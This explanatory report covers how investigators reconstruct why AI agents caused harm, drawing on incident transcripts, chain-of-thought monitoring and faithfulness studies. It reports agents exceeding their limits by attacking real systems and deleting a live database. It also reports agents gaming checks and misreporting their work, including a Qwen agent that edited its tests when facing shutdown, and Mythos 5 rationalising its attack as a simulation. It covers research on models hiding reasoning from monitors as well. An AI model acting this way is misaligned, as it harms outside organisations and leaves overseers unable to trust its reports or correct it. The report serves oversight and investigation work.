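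The analysts ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the attackers. The team found no sign that an analyst had lied but was not confident that it would have noticed. Simple counts were also uncertain. At least 20% of the agents had shown a clear interest in tampering with their records under a strict reading of the transcripts, while looser criteria gave around 50%.

Anthropic's search for similar incidents in its own tests went wrong at an earlier stage. It began on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and covered about 141,000 transcripts from tests in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. A week later Anthropic reported three incidents, the earliest from April. But it had used an AI agent to choose which transcripts to search, and that selection left out a set of runs that also had internet access. SecurityWeek reported that the company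 found these runs in August, while gathering material for METR's investigation. They included the Opus 4.6 incident from January.

Anthropic only then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and picked out 9.2 million transcripts, just under 2%, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents again and, Anthropic says, no others "of similar or worse severity". The size of the search is reassuring, but Claude didn't review transcripts in which the first scan found no sign of internet access.

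The phrase about severity also needs a careful reading, because the September result did not mean that there was nothing else to find. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases in which Claude had acted improperly on real websites. In one type, it submitted a sensitive form that it should not have. In another, it worked around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token. Anthropic considers these cases significantly less severe than the four break-ins, so the two statements are consistent.

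In both companies' investigations, the largest known gap came from the choice of what to read. The January incident was not in the material selected, so a better reader would not have found it.

### Whether the reader should see the agent's reasoning

Anthropic also tested whether one of its monitors, an AI system that checks transcripts after the event, would have caught the first three incidents. In the most serious one, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which most Python software comes, while repeatedly writing that the internet around it was a simulation. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. When Anthropic removed the model's written reasoning and left the tool calls and results, the figure rose to about 50%. The reasoning had led the monitor to classify the actions as causing no real harm.

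What the agent wrote can still be useful evidence. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the monitor flagged the run, probably only because the model noticed the harm it was doing and wrote about it. The tool calls and results raised no alarm, and Anthropic suggests that it may be hard to see from the transcript alone that the model had harmed anyone.

It is probably sensible to have each transcript read twice, once with the reasoning and once without it, and a person should review any transcript where the two readings disagree. This doubles the amount of reading, which is manageable for one incident but a serious burden for 9.2 million transcripts.

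### Finding the step that went wrong

Automated failure attribution is the narrower task of finding where a failed run went wrong. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang et al., 2025) introduced the best-known test of it, Who&When, a benchmark of logs from teams of AI agents that gave a wrong final answer. For each log, annotators marked the earliest step whose error caused the failure, and a model has to find that step. Step accuracy is the share of logs in which the model picks the right step. Agent accuracy is more lenient, counting every log in which the chosen step belongs to the right agent.

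In the original methods, a model read the whole log at once, went through it step by step, or repeatedly halved it and decided which half held the error. All three did badly at finding the step with the error, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), a survey of the field.

Newer models do better, but still not well enough to rely on. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests five recent commercial models on the benchmark, whose short logs average 9 steps and long logs 29.

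| Model | Right step, short logs | Right step, long logs | Right agent, long logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 51% | 25% | 57% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52% | 36% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 43% | 29% | 68% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46% | 39% | 79% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 51% | 36% | 82% |

Random guessing on a 29-step log would be right about 3% of the time, so these models do better than chance. Their ranking is weaker evidence than it seems. The scores on the long logs are all multiples of 1/28, which implies a test of just 28 logs, and the best model got only four more right than the worst. GPT-5.6 Sol, which did most of the reading for Wijk and colleagues, came last on the long logs, but its job for them was mostly to find and describe kinds of behaviour, which is a different task.

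Zheng and colleagues argue that AI models reading logs hold more information than their answers show. They trained linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, on the internal activity of seven small open models as the models read the logs. On the long logs, the probes picked the right step 18% to 29% of the time. For the largest Qwen model they tested, the probe scored 29%, while the best prompting method scored 7%. Part of that improvement may come from training, because the probe had learned from labeled examples and the prompted model had not. The method also requires access to a model's internals, which an outside investigator seldom has.

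Real incidents are harder than the benchmark in at least two ways. They can be longer (the Mythos 5 run lasted 1,881 actions), and they may not have the single decisive error that the benchmark assumes. Other researchers have begun to relax that assumption. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) also reports a score that accepts an answer within a fixed number of steps of the right one. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) combines several annotations of each failure, and grades the model's explanation as well as its choice of step.

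The clinic case shows why the assumption is a problem. One person might blame the search that returned only Leah's appointments, while another might blame the first cancellation, when the agent could still have asked. The missing confirmation step is at least as good a candidate, but no method of this kind could pick it, because it was never a step in the run. For now, an investigator can reasonably use these tools to decide where to start reading, but not to decide what caused the harm.

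### What a complete log would still leave out

Even if every layer of the log had survived, with accurate times and no false entries, it would show the model's inputs and outputs, including its written reasoning, but not why the model acted.

A log also records only what happens on the systems that keep it. Fifteen outside machines installed the package that Mythos 5 uploaded. Anthropic believes they all belonged to security companies, which install new packages in isolation to check them for danger. That may well be right, and it would mean the harm was limited. But the transcript shows only what those machines sent back to the agent. The companies that own the machines have the records of what else happened on them.

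Actions that the agent didn't take are the hardest to find. Wijk and colleagues searched their transcripts for agents that had tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack. They found none, though between three and six had briefly considered it in writing. The transcripts can't show whether any of the others considered it without writing it down.

To notice an omission, a reader needs some idea of what the agent should have done. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* describes a recent method, AgentRx, in which a model first lists the rules a correct run should satisfy and then checks every step against them. For the clinic, an obvious rule would be to ask the manager whenever a name fits more than one member of staff. But the booking system returned only the first match, so the transcript contains no sign of a second Marsh. The run would pass the check, and only a reader who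 knew both Marshes would notice the mistake in the log.

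## Whether an agent's explanation matches why it acted

An agent's own words are the only part of the record that states its reasons, so investigators need to know how far to trust them. Suppose the clinic's manager asks the agent why it cancelled Leah's appointments, and it replies that hers was the only name the search returned. The log shows that this is true, but it may not be why the agent cancelled them.

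### Faithful, plausible and honest

Suppose the agent's memory also held the March note about "L. Marsh", and that without it the agent would have asked the manager which Marsh was off. The reply is then unfaithful, because it leaves out the note that changed what the agent did. It is still plausible, meaning that a reader finds it convincing. Whether it is also dishonest depends on how the model produced it. The model may have drawn on the note when it wrote the reply and left it out, or it may have pieced together a likely explanation from the log.

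*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) considers a case where researchers know that something changed a model's answer, but the model's explanation doesn't mention it. The computation that produced the explanation may have ignored that influence or used it without naming it. An outsider can rarely tell which, because the transcript looks the same either way and only the model's internal activity could settle the question. An inquiry can fairly call an agent's report dishonest if the agent's earlier reasoning contradicts it. If the cause appears nowhere in the transcript, the inquiry can at most call the report "unfaithful", and even that requires some other proof of the cause.

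A plausible explanation is poor evidence of why an agent acted. *Mind the Gap* reports that when models with 1 to 70 billion parameters explained their own answers on three classification tasks, the explanations largely agreed with human judgement but did not fully match the reasoning the models had used. This is unsurprising because the models were trained on human writing, which is full of the usual reasons for doing things.

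Much of the recent research measures monitorability, which is less demanding than faithfulness. A chain of thought is monitorable if a reader can use it to tell that an agent is doing something dangerous. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes the two properties and breaks part of monitorability down into legibility (whether a person can follow the reasoning) and coverage (whether all the reasoning the model needed is there). An agent that writes "I'll use the password I found" has revealed what it is doing, even if it gives a false reason for wanting to get in.

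### Before the act, after it, or in a new session

What an explanation can be evidence of depends on when the agent wrote it. Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts can be part of the cause, because each word a language model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If the clinic's agent writes "only one match, so go ahead", that sentence may help cause the cancellations. It may also have no effect, if the model would have cancelled the appointments whatever it had written.

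An explanation that an agent gives later in the same run can't have caused the action it explains. *What Would Falsify It?* says that a separate computation produces the explanation, starting from the answer already given, and may not draw on whatever drove the decision. To reply, the model processes the text of the run again, with no private record to consult. This recreates much of the internal activity that accompanied the decision, but the model can still base its explanation on what the text appears to show. Some products also remove earlier reasoning before the next question arrives, which leaves the model with even less information.

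A new session is even further removed from the original run. If the manager pastes the log into a fresh conversation and asks "Why did you do this?", the model will probably answer in the first person, even though it is reading about the run for the first time and may be a different version. Its answer can be perceptive, but the first-person wording is no reason to give it more weight than another careful reader's.

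### What current models can do without writing it down

Reasoning that an agent writes before it acts is the best of these explanations, but it is becoming less complete. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, report that many of the properties that make agents monitorable are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

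One of those properties is a model's need to write in order to think. AISI's researchers gave models maths problems to solve without writing out their working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the study, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). The best earlier model had solved problems that would take such a student about six minutes.

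Both figures are estimates of difficulty, and mathematics may be a special case. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* used a wider set of tasks to estimate how long a task Astra can complete half the time without writing out its reasoning. The length was probably 15 to 40 minutes, but it could have been anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour because Astra solved nearly all the tasks. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

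At the clinic, a person would need a few seconds to work out which Marsh the manager meant. A current model can do this without writing down any of its reasoning, so a transcript of the decision could be short and sensible but omit the part that mattered, which is how the model settled on one Marsh.

The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Jeffrey Wang and colleagues, examines how each stage of a model's development affects how well it can reason without writing the steps down. The researchers found that this ability improves as the model gets better at predicting text in its initial training, which is a large part of how developers make models more capable. Reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success, can also increase the model's control over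 what it writes in its chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies for monitorability, but conclude that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor.

AISI tested that kind of control by telling models to leave specified content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones, 凤凰网 reports, but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI gives no figure for how often models do this in ordinary use, without being told to.

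So these results are no evidence that agents routinely hide their motives. They matter to an investigator mainly because they make it harder to draw conclusions from what an agent didn't write. For example, if an agent never wrote about deceiving anyone, that is now weaker evidence that it had no plan to, and it is worth very little for a decision that a person could make in a minute or two. It used to be fair evidence.

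### Hints that the explanation leaves out

To detect an unfaithful explanation, researchers need to know what actually caused the model's answer, and the simplest way is to introduce the cause themselves. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researchers check whether the explanation mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced a version of this test in 2023 and found explanations that justified the biased answer without mentioning the bias. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic used it on newer models trained to reason at length before answering, and these often left out the hint too.

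*Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) describes a later, larger test of 12 reasoning models that anyone can download. It covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced the answer.

| Where the model acknowledged the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Only in its reasoning | 55.4% |
| In both its reasoning and its answer | About 32% |
| Only in its answer | 0.5% |
| In neither | 11.8% |

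The models mentioned the hint in their reasoning in almost 88% of cases, but in their answers in only about 33%. How often they left it out of their answers varied widely by model and kind of hint. In the worst combinations, the hint appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer in more than 90% of cases, and one of the kinds of hint in these combinations is labelled "unethical". People investigating a harm would most want disclosure in those cases.

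An agent's final report is less revealing than its reasoning. Outside investigators may have little choice but to rely on the report, because some developers release summaries of a model's reasoning instead of the original, and a summary may omit the one sentence that mentions the real cause.

Planted hints are an imperfect guide to real incidents. They can reveal only the influences that researchers thought to plant, and nobody at the clinic would have thought to plant a note from March. They also work badly on the most capable models, which tend to resist them, as *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne et al., 2026) points out. And because models vary between runs, a switch to B can be chance. For this reason, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues against treating a single run as definitive evidence of faithfulness. It also warns that asking a model to explain itself may change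 its decision.

### Editing the reasoning and looking inside the model

Another approach is to alter a model's reasoning and see whether its answer changes. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic cut models' reasoning short, or inserted mistakes into it, and then had the models answer. If the answer is the same with half the reasoning missing, the missing half probably had little effect on it. The results differed widely between tasks, so a faithfulness score from one kind of task may not apply to another.

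Researchers can also compare an explanation with the model's internal activity. In a 2025 example, Anthropic researchers traced two parallel processes in a Claude model as it added two numbers. One estimated the rough size of the sum and the other worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in school, adding the columns and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the method it described was valid, but it was not the method the model had used.

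*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) shows that a model's answer is sometimes fixed before it writes any reasoning.

1. The researchers averaged a model's internal activity, just before the reasoning began, over questions that went on to get one answer. They did the same for questions that got another answer. The difference between the two averages let them predict the answer to other questions before the model had written a word.
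2. They added that difference to the model's activity, or subtracted it, and the model changed its answer. So the pattern helped to cause the answer and was more than a sign of it.
3. They read the reasoning that the model wrote on its way to the wrong answer they had pushed it towards.

In some cases the model made up facts that supported the wrong answer, which the paper calls confabulation. In others the facts were true but the conclusion did not follow. Quite often both the facts and the logic were bad. At the clinic, a confabulated explanation would be "The rota shows Leah is away on Thursday, so cancel hers". An explanation with bad logic would be "Two people are called L. Marsh, so it must be Leah". An investigator could catch the made-up rota by checking the log to see whether the model had looked it up, and the bad inference by reading carefully. But neither check would reveal what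 had led the model to choose Leah.

A newer method turns the internal activity into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train one copy of a model to describe a snapshot of internal activity in ordinary language, and another copy to rebuild the snapshot from the description alone. The more accurately the second copy rebuilds the snapshot, the more information about it the description must carry.

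Anthropic used this method when it examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. Investigators would want to know about such a belief. If Claude Mythos 5 had never written that it thought the internet was a simulation, the transcript of its PyPI upload would have looked much more like a deliberate attack.

The descriptions can't be assumed to be true either, because the training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't require faithful wording. The team therefore checked its findings on Opus 4.6 using independent methods.

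### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Written reasoning remains the best evidence of what an agent was planning. When a task is too hard for a model to do without writing, the model has to write down at least some of the steps, and people can read them. Unwritten reasoning that would take a student 40 minutes is a big advance, but the attack on Hugging Face lasted days and needed plans that agents could store and share. Wijk and colleagues could identify the agents' interest in the scorer only because the agents had written about it at length.

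OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, which predates GPT-6 Astra, reports that watching a model's reasoning for misbehaviour can be far more effective than watching its actions and outputs alone. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave coding agents chances to cheat, and the reasoning showed that nearly every agent that cheated knew what it was doing. What the agents then told the user varied widely between models. Some disclosed the cheating at least partly, while others stated or implied that the code met the specification when it did not.

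In one episode, an agent running on Qwen3.7-Plus and facing a threat of shutdown edited the file that tested its work. It reasoned that the test was wrong and that "a human auditor should understand that the fix was necessary". It never submitted a report. An investigator would learn from the log of actions that the agent had changed the test. The investigator would need the reasoning to learn that the agent had considered how the change would look to an auditor, which might help a developer prevent a repeat.

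An explicit plan in an agent's reasoning is stronger evidence of why it acted than the absence of one, particularly if the agent then carries the plan out. But the plan may still omit some of the agent's reasons. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) reports experiments on four models from the Qwen-3 and Gemma-4 families in which monitoring sometimes failed even though the models needed the reasoning to reach the answer. Earlier demonstrations of misleading reasoning had used tasks that the models could do without written reasoning. One possible explanation is that a model can write out every calculation it needs without mentioning why it chose one starting point over another.

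Developers can also damage the evidence without meaning to, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes several ways this could happen. If a developer trains a model's final answers to look good to a rater, the training can also push the reasoning to look good, because largely the same network writes both. If a developer keeps using the reasoning to find and fix cheating, it may end up selecting models whose reasoning looks clean over several rounds of training. An inquiry that relies on a chain of thought should ask the developer whether it rewarded or penalised the model for what appeared there.

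### What agents say when confronted

The case for trusting an agent's later answers is much weaker. In July 2025, software investor Jason Lemkin was using Replit, a service whose AI agent writes and runs code. The agent deleted a live company database with thousands of entries during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything.

Lemkin wanted the data back, but wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the agent said a rollback (restoring an earlier saved version) was impossible in this case because it had destroyed every version of the database. Later in the same post, Lemkin wrote, "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work." The Stack quoted a description of the feature that lists database changes among the things a rollback covers. Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin came to think the agent had either made up its answer or not known what recovery options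 existed.

The agent also confessed when Lemkin pressed it, writing that it had "made a catastrophic error in judgment" and "panicked", according to Tom's Hardware. Lemkin could test its claim about the rollback by trying one, and the claim was false. Nobody could similarly check whether it had panicked, so there is little reason to trust that part of its account more than the false claim about the rollback.

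Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, didn't mention panic when he announced that the company was automatically separating development databases from those holding live data. The change points to a more useful cause, which is that the agent had access to the live database.

Agents seem to admit fault very readily. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to judge which of several answers a teenager had written, then told them which one it was and asked them to explain their reasoning. Across 603 sessions, only four explanations blamed the text or the set-up. One model opened 108 of its 114 explanations by thanking the user. The study treats such explanations as a genre of plausible text and a poor guide to how the models made their original judgements.

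If an agent accepts blame whether or not it was at fault, its confession doesn't help an investigator tell whether the agent made a bad decision or a tool was faulty. The agent at the clinic might apologize to the manager for "failing to check which Marsh was meant" even if its search tool had hidden the second Marsh.

Agents admit mistakes much less often while working than they claim to when asked. *AgentHabit* (2026) compares what 14 models reported about their habits with what they did on everyday tasks. When asked how they typically handle their own errors, the models chose "explicit admission" in 96.4% of responses, but it made up only 22.9% of their error-handling behaviour in the tasks. They also claimed to deliver complete, usable work 97.9% of the time, but were observed doing so 57% of the time. Although the instructions asked for typical rather than ideal behaviour, the models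 seem to have described how a good assistant should behave.

In *The Talker Does Not Control The Doer (in Current AIs)*, Yudkowsky (2026) suggests that this mismatch arises because the part of an AI that talks to users and apologises to them does not control the part that does the work, and may know little about it. He compares the talking part to Schulenburg, the German ambassador who spent early 1941 reassuring Moscow, probably sincerely, and learned of the invasion only hours before it began.

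The ambassador analogy fits the Replit case well, but it rests on personal observation of two models and does not identify separate parts inside them. The experiments on planted hints and the cheating agents also count against a strong version of it, since the reasoning in those cases often contained the facts that the answer or report left out. The analogy covers only failures of self-explanation that look like ignorance, not those that look like concealment.

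### Whether a model has any special view of itself

People can't reliably report their own reasons either. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reviewed experiments in which people gave confident but mistaken explanations of their own choices. In the best-known experiment, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to choose the rightmost pair. They said they chose it for its quality, and none of them mentioned its position. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (2026) links this work to confabulation in patients with certain brain injuries, who sincerely believe the false explanations they give. The same thing happens in patients whose brain hemispheres have been surgically disconnected. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts how the hemisphere that handles language will explain an action that the other one started,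 without access to the real cause.

Nisbett and Wilson also noticed that outsiders, told only about the situation, often guessed the same reasons that the participants gave, which suggested the participants were guessing too. Researchers can make the same comparison for AI by testing whether a model explains or predicts its own behaviour better than another model could. If it does, it may have what *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) calls privileged access to its own internals.

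In 2024, Binder and colleagues tested whether models could predict their own behaviour better than a second model trained on examples of that behaviour. They could on simple tasks, but not on harder ones.

The strongest recent evidence in favour of self-explanations also comes from a test of prediction. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation faithful if it helps an observer predict more accurately how the model will behave on related inputs. In their test, an observer sees a model's answer to a question, with or without its explanation, and predicts the model's answer to a slightly different question. If the clinic's agent says it acted because the search returned one name, an observer would predict that it would have stopped to ask if the search had returned two.

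By this measure, self-explanations carry information, and they helped more than explanations written by other models, even stronger ones. That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model only gives the explanation any outsider would give. But Mayne and colleagues also found that 5–15% of self-explanations were egregiously misleading, so the average benefit gives little assurance to an inquiry that has only one explanation of one harm.

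The test also doesn't show whether an explanation identifies what would have had to be different for the harm not to happen, which is what an investigator usually wants to know. According to Mayne's summary of an earlier paper, *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, models asked for a change that would have altered their decision could not reliably provide a good one. An explanation can therefore help a reader predict an agent's behaviour in general but fail to identify the condition that mattered in a particular incident.

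In late 2025 Jack Lindsey at Anthropic began testing introspection more directly, using a method called concept injection. The experimenter records the internal activity that goes with an idea, such as bread, adds it to the model's activity during an unrelated exchange, and asks whether the model notices an injected thought. Because the experimenter knows which idea was added, they can check the model's report against it. Some Claude models could sometimes detect and name the idea, though they usually failed.

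A model can give a correct report without having observed itself. Injecting "bread" might make it more likely to write the word in any context, and a strong disturbance might make it more likely to answer yes to any question. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) repeated a year's worth of these experiments on a wide range of models and tested several such alternatives. The results were "fairly messy", and other factors could account for much of what looked like introspection. Only the leading companies can run the same tests on their most capable models, and Shiller argues that they now need to show that those models are different. Until a developer has shown this for the model involved in an incident, investigators should give little weight to the model's statement that it "noticed" or "felt" something.

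Investigators can return a model to the moment before the harm, with no memory of what it did next, change the detail it gave as its reason, and see whether it acts differently. Anthropic did this with transcripts from its 2026 incidents. Nisbett and Wilson couldn't run the same test on shoppers who had chosen a pair of stockings, because the shoppers would have remembered their first choice.

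## How an agent's explanation can be tested

Anthropic's investigation of its 2026 incidents is probably the most detailed public attempt to test agents' stated reasons for their actions. The Claude models were doing capture-the-flag exercises, which are hacking tests like those in ExploitGym. The prompt set no limits on where they could search and wrongly stated that they had no internet access. Three models that Anthropic studied in depth, Mythos 5, Opus 4.7 and an internal research model, attacked real organisations and wrote reasons that made the attacks seem acceptable.

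### How Anthropic's account changed

At first Anthropic largely accepted those reasons. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) stated that Claude "believed" the systems it first encountered were part of the simulation, and called the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". It added that Mythos 5 ideally would not have gone as far as it did, whatever the model believed.

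In its July account, Anthropic also compared the three models. Opus 4.7, the oldest, recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, then convinced itself that it was not. The internal research model, the newest, stopped once it worked out that its target was real. Anthropic warned that three incidents were not a controlled comparison, but said the pattern was consistent with more advanced models behaving better.

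Others retold the story with less caution. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* reported that Mythos 5 had uploaded its malicious package "believing it was part of a simulation", without mentioning that the evidence for this belief was the model's own reasoning.

By 31 August, Anthropic was also describing two faults in the models (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). One was motivated reasoning, in that the models may have interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them keep believing they were in a simulation. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had not yet determined whether the models had knowingly disregarded signs that the systems were real.

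Nine days later, Anthropic withdrew the July claim. "We should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed," it wrote, when the only basis was what Claude had said it believed. Anthropic said it made the mistake because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on investigating why models misbehave, observes that when researchers have looked more closely at worrying behaviour, they have mostly found benign explanations. In this case, however, closer study weakened the initial benign explanation.

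The later account was at first less accurate than the July one on two points. It said that the package had stayed online for about 90 minutes and that the internal model had got into several neighbouring systems. The next day, Anthropic corrected these to less than an hour and one system, close to what it had said in July.

### The four methods

The clinic's agent blames the search that returned only one name, while the manager suspects the March note about "L. Marsh". Investigators can use Anthropic's methods to examine this in four ways.

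The simplest test is to read the agent's chain of thought alongside its actions. If the agent wrote "my notes say L. Marsh is Leah", the manager has a good lead. If it didn't mention the note, the note may still have influenced it, because models don't write down everything that affects them.

Investigators can also ask follow-up questions in the middle of the run. They cut the transcript at a chosen point, insert a question as if a person had interrupted, and collect many answers. This is better than asking afterwards because the model has not yet seen what it went on to do, so it has no outcome to explain away. But the wording affects the answers. Anthropic found that "What's going on?" frequently got a different response from "Are you connected to the real internet?" In the clinic example, asking "Which Marsh is off?" would reveal to the model that there are two Marshes.

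Resampling tests a suspected cause by changing it.

1. Choose a point just before the harmful action, such as the moment before the first cancellation.
2. Run the model from there many times without changing anything. This shows how often the action happens anyway.
3. Change one thing, such as deleting the March note, and run it the same number of times.
4. Compare how often the model takes the action.

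Suppose the agent cancels the appointments in 90 of 100 unchanged runs. If it still cancels in 88 of 100 runs without the note, the note probably made little difference. If it cancels in only 20, the note mattered a great deal, and an explanation that leaves it out is unfaithful. This test's weakness is that the altered situation is artificial. When Anthropic let a rerun continue for several steps, another Claude model had to make up the results of the tool calls.

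The last method is to examine the model's internal activity. Anthropic used natural language autoencoders, which turn that activity into text, and the template lens, which measures how closely the activity at one point resembles the average activity just before a particular word, such as "perhaps". The autoencoders' text can contain made-up details, and the lens gives only a score for a single word. Anthropic regards agreement between the two tools as meaningful evidence that an idea was present in the model's activity.

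Reading a model's reasoning and asking it questions both depend on the model being able to identify why it acted and report that honestly. Resampling and tools that examine the model's internals don't depend on this, so they can reveal a bias that the model can't report.

### What Mythos 5 said about the evidence

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that if the internet was real, publishing the package would be a real attack and "NOT okay". It then decided the internet was simulated, partly because the systems showed the date as 2026. It never seriously reconsidered, and when outside machines began installing the package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

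Anthropic first checked whether the model could recognise the signs at all. It showed separate instances of Mythos 5 each tool output on its own and asked whether the output was evidence of a real or a simulated system. They judged 79% of the outputs to be signs of a real one. In the original run, the model's reasoning had clearly done so in only three cases, or about 1%. It had described 72% of the outputs as part of the simulation and had not addressed the question for the other 27%. (If three cases are about 1%, the comparison covers roughly 270 outputs, far fewer than the run's 1,881 actions.)

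So Mythos 5 could read the evidence correctly. But the gap between 1% and 79% probably overstates its bias, because the separate instances were answering a direct question while the original model was working on a task. They also saw none of the earlier context, including Anthropic's assurance that there was no internet access, which gave the original model a legitimate reason for some doubt. Adding only that assurance to what the separate instances saw would show how much of the gap it explains.

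In a second test, Mythos 5 was asked throughout the run whether its actions could affect real systems. Shortly after it committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. That fell to around 15% by action 250 and near zero when it published the package, around action 1,400. The model had met more and more evidence of a real internet in the meantime, so an unbiased reader of that evidence should have acknowledged the possibility more often.

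The answers also shifted when the software compacted the transcript, replacing older material with a summary to save space. Admissions fell to near zero after the first compaction and rose to about 40% after the second. Mythos 5's stated beliefs seem to have depended heavily on the text in its context.

The model's answers also depended on who it was told would read them. When the researchers described the question as a private note that operators would not read, the share of answers admitting possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. Anthropic takes this to suggest that the model suppresses such concerns when communicating with people. But calling the question private may instead have hinted that there was something to confess. The company says the effect is not large.

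Mythos 5's answers were least consistent when it was challenged. When it admitted some chance of real harm, the researchers asked why it was continuing. In 56% of these cases, it withdrew the admission and insisted that everything was simulated. It stopped or scaled back in only 7%. In one exchange, it put the chance that its target was real at 5%. When asked why it was going ahead anyway, it called the figure a "lazy hedge" and lowered it to 1–2% or less without any new evidence.

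Anthropic concludes that when a model gives two contradictory answers, at least one can't be an honest report of what it believes. That is true, but the model wasn't necessarily hiding its real estimate. It may have had no settled estimate and produced whichever number fitted the question.

### What changed its actions

If the July explanation was right and Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the internet was simulated, making the internet look real should have made it attack less often. The researchers tested this by rerunning five steps from the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to the upload.

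| Change to the transcript | How often it wrote that the target might be real | How often it acted outside the test environment |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 11% | About 45% |
| Added signs of a real system | About 88% | About 45% |
| Added signs of a simulation | Almost never | About 45% |

The added evidence changed what the model wrote but had no clear effect on what it did. In one rerun, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation, and that it was "proceeding regardless". The researchers got a similar result when they started from an earlier point in the run, before the model had done anything harmful.

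Adding a single line stating that the host was live on the public internet and not a replica cut uploads by the original route to 0%. In 22% of reruns, however, the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

The best reading of these results is that Mythos 5 would stop if it knew the target was real, but treated any remaining doubt as permission to continue. The simulation was not a mere excuse, because then the unambiguous line should have made no difference. Nor was the model sincerely trying to avoid real targets, because then stronger evidence should have made it more careful well before it was certain.

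Momentum may be part of the reason. In another test, the researchers inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The model stopped in 90% of reruns when it had just read the reminder, 55% after one more turn, and 40% after three. Without a reminder it never stopped. The other two models showed the same pattern. Investigators who find a clear prohibition at the top of a transcript therefore can't assume that the prohibition still had much influence a thousand actions later.

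Anthropic also tested other models by giving them Mythos 5's transcript up to the decision to upload. Mythos 5 itself declined to take the next step in about 23% of reruns from that point. All eight other models declined more often. Opus 4.8 declined in about 80% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in all of them. This counts against blaming the faulty set-up alone, since the other models behaved better in the same set-up. The comparison is rough because it covers one step and the other models were continuing a run they had not started.

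### Inside the model and back to its training

The internal evidence supports the same conclusion but is much weaker. In sentences where Mythos 5 called the environment simulated, the template lens found activity associated with words such as "probably" slightly more often than in a matched comparison (11.6% of positions against 8.2%). In 44 of the 234 actions where Mythos 5's reasoning explicitly described a simulation, the autoencoders produced text indicating that something was real.

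That is 19%, but an investigator can't tell whether it shows a lot of hidden doubt without knowing how often the same tool reports "this is real" when a model is in a simulation and has no reason to doubt that it is.

The researchers also applied the autoencoders to 2,430 answers in which the model had called its actions harmless and its environment simulated. They found a stable sign of rationalisation in 103 of them, or 4%. One description read "building a justification for continuing". Anthropic acknowledges that the tool may only have been describing the text, because in these answers the model was writing out an argument that would allow it to continue. The investigation found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being dishonest.

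The explanation may also come from the model's training. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's reinforcement learning episodes, the model justified reckless, dishonest or destructive behaviour on the grounds that a website or application was fake, which was true. Anthropic suggests that models trained mostly in simulations may tend to conclude that they are in one whenever they are unsure. If so, "this is a simulation" could be partly a habit from training rather than a careful observation or a deliberate lie.

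This remains a hypothesis, because such episodes became rarer as training went on and Anthropic could not identify a single root cause. It did find that a version of Mythos 5 trained on more exercises about respecting limits scored better on a test of biased reasoning.

### Why the other two models need different explanations

Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target with nearly the same name. It never relied on the idea of a simulation, and its reasoning described a real website with real users. When the researchers interrupted it, in 89% of answers it said that the company was real, and in 75% it said that it had permission to be there.

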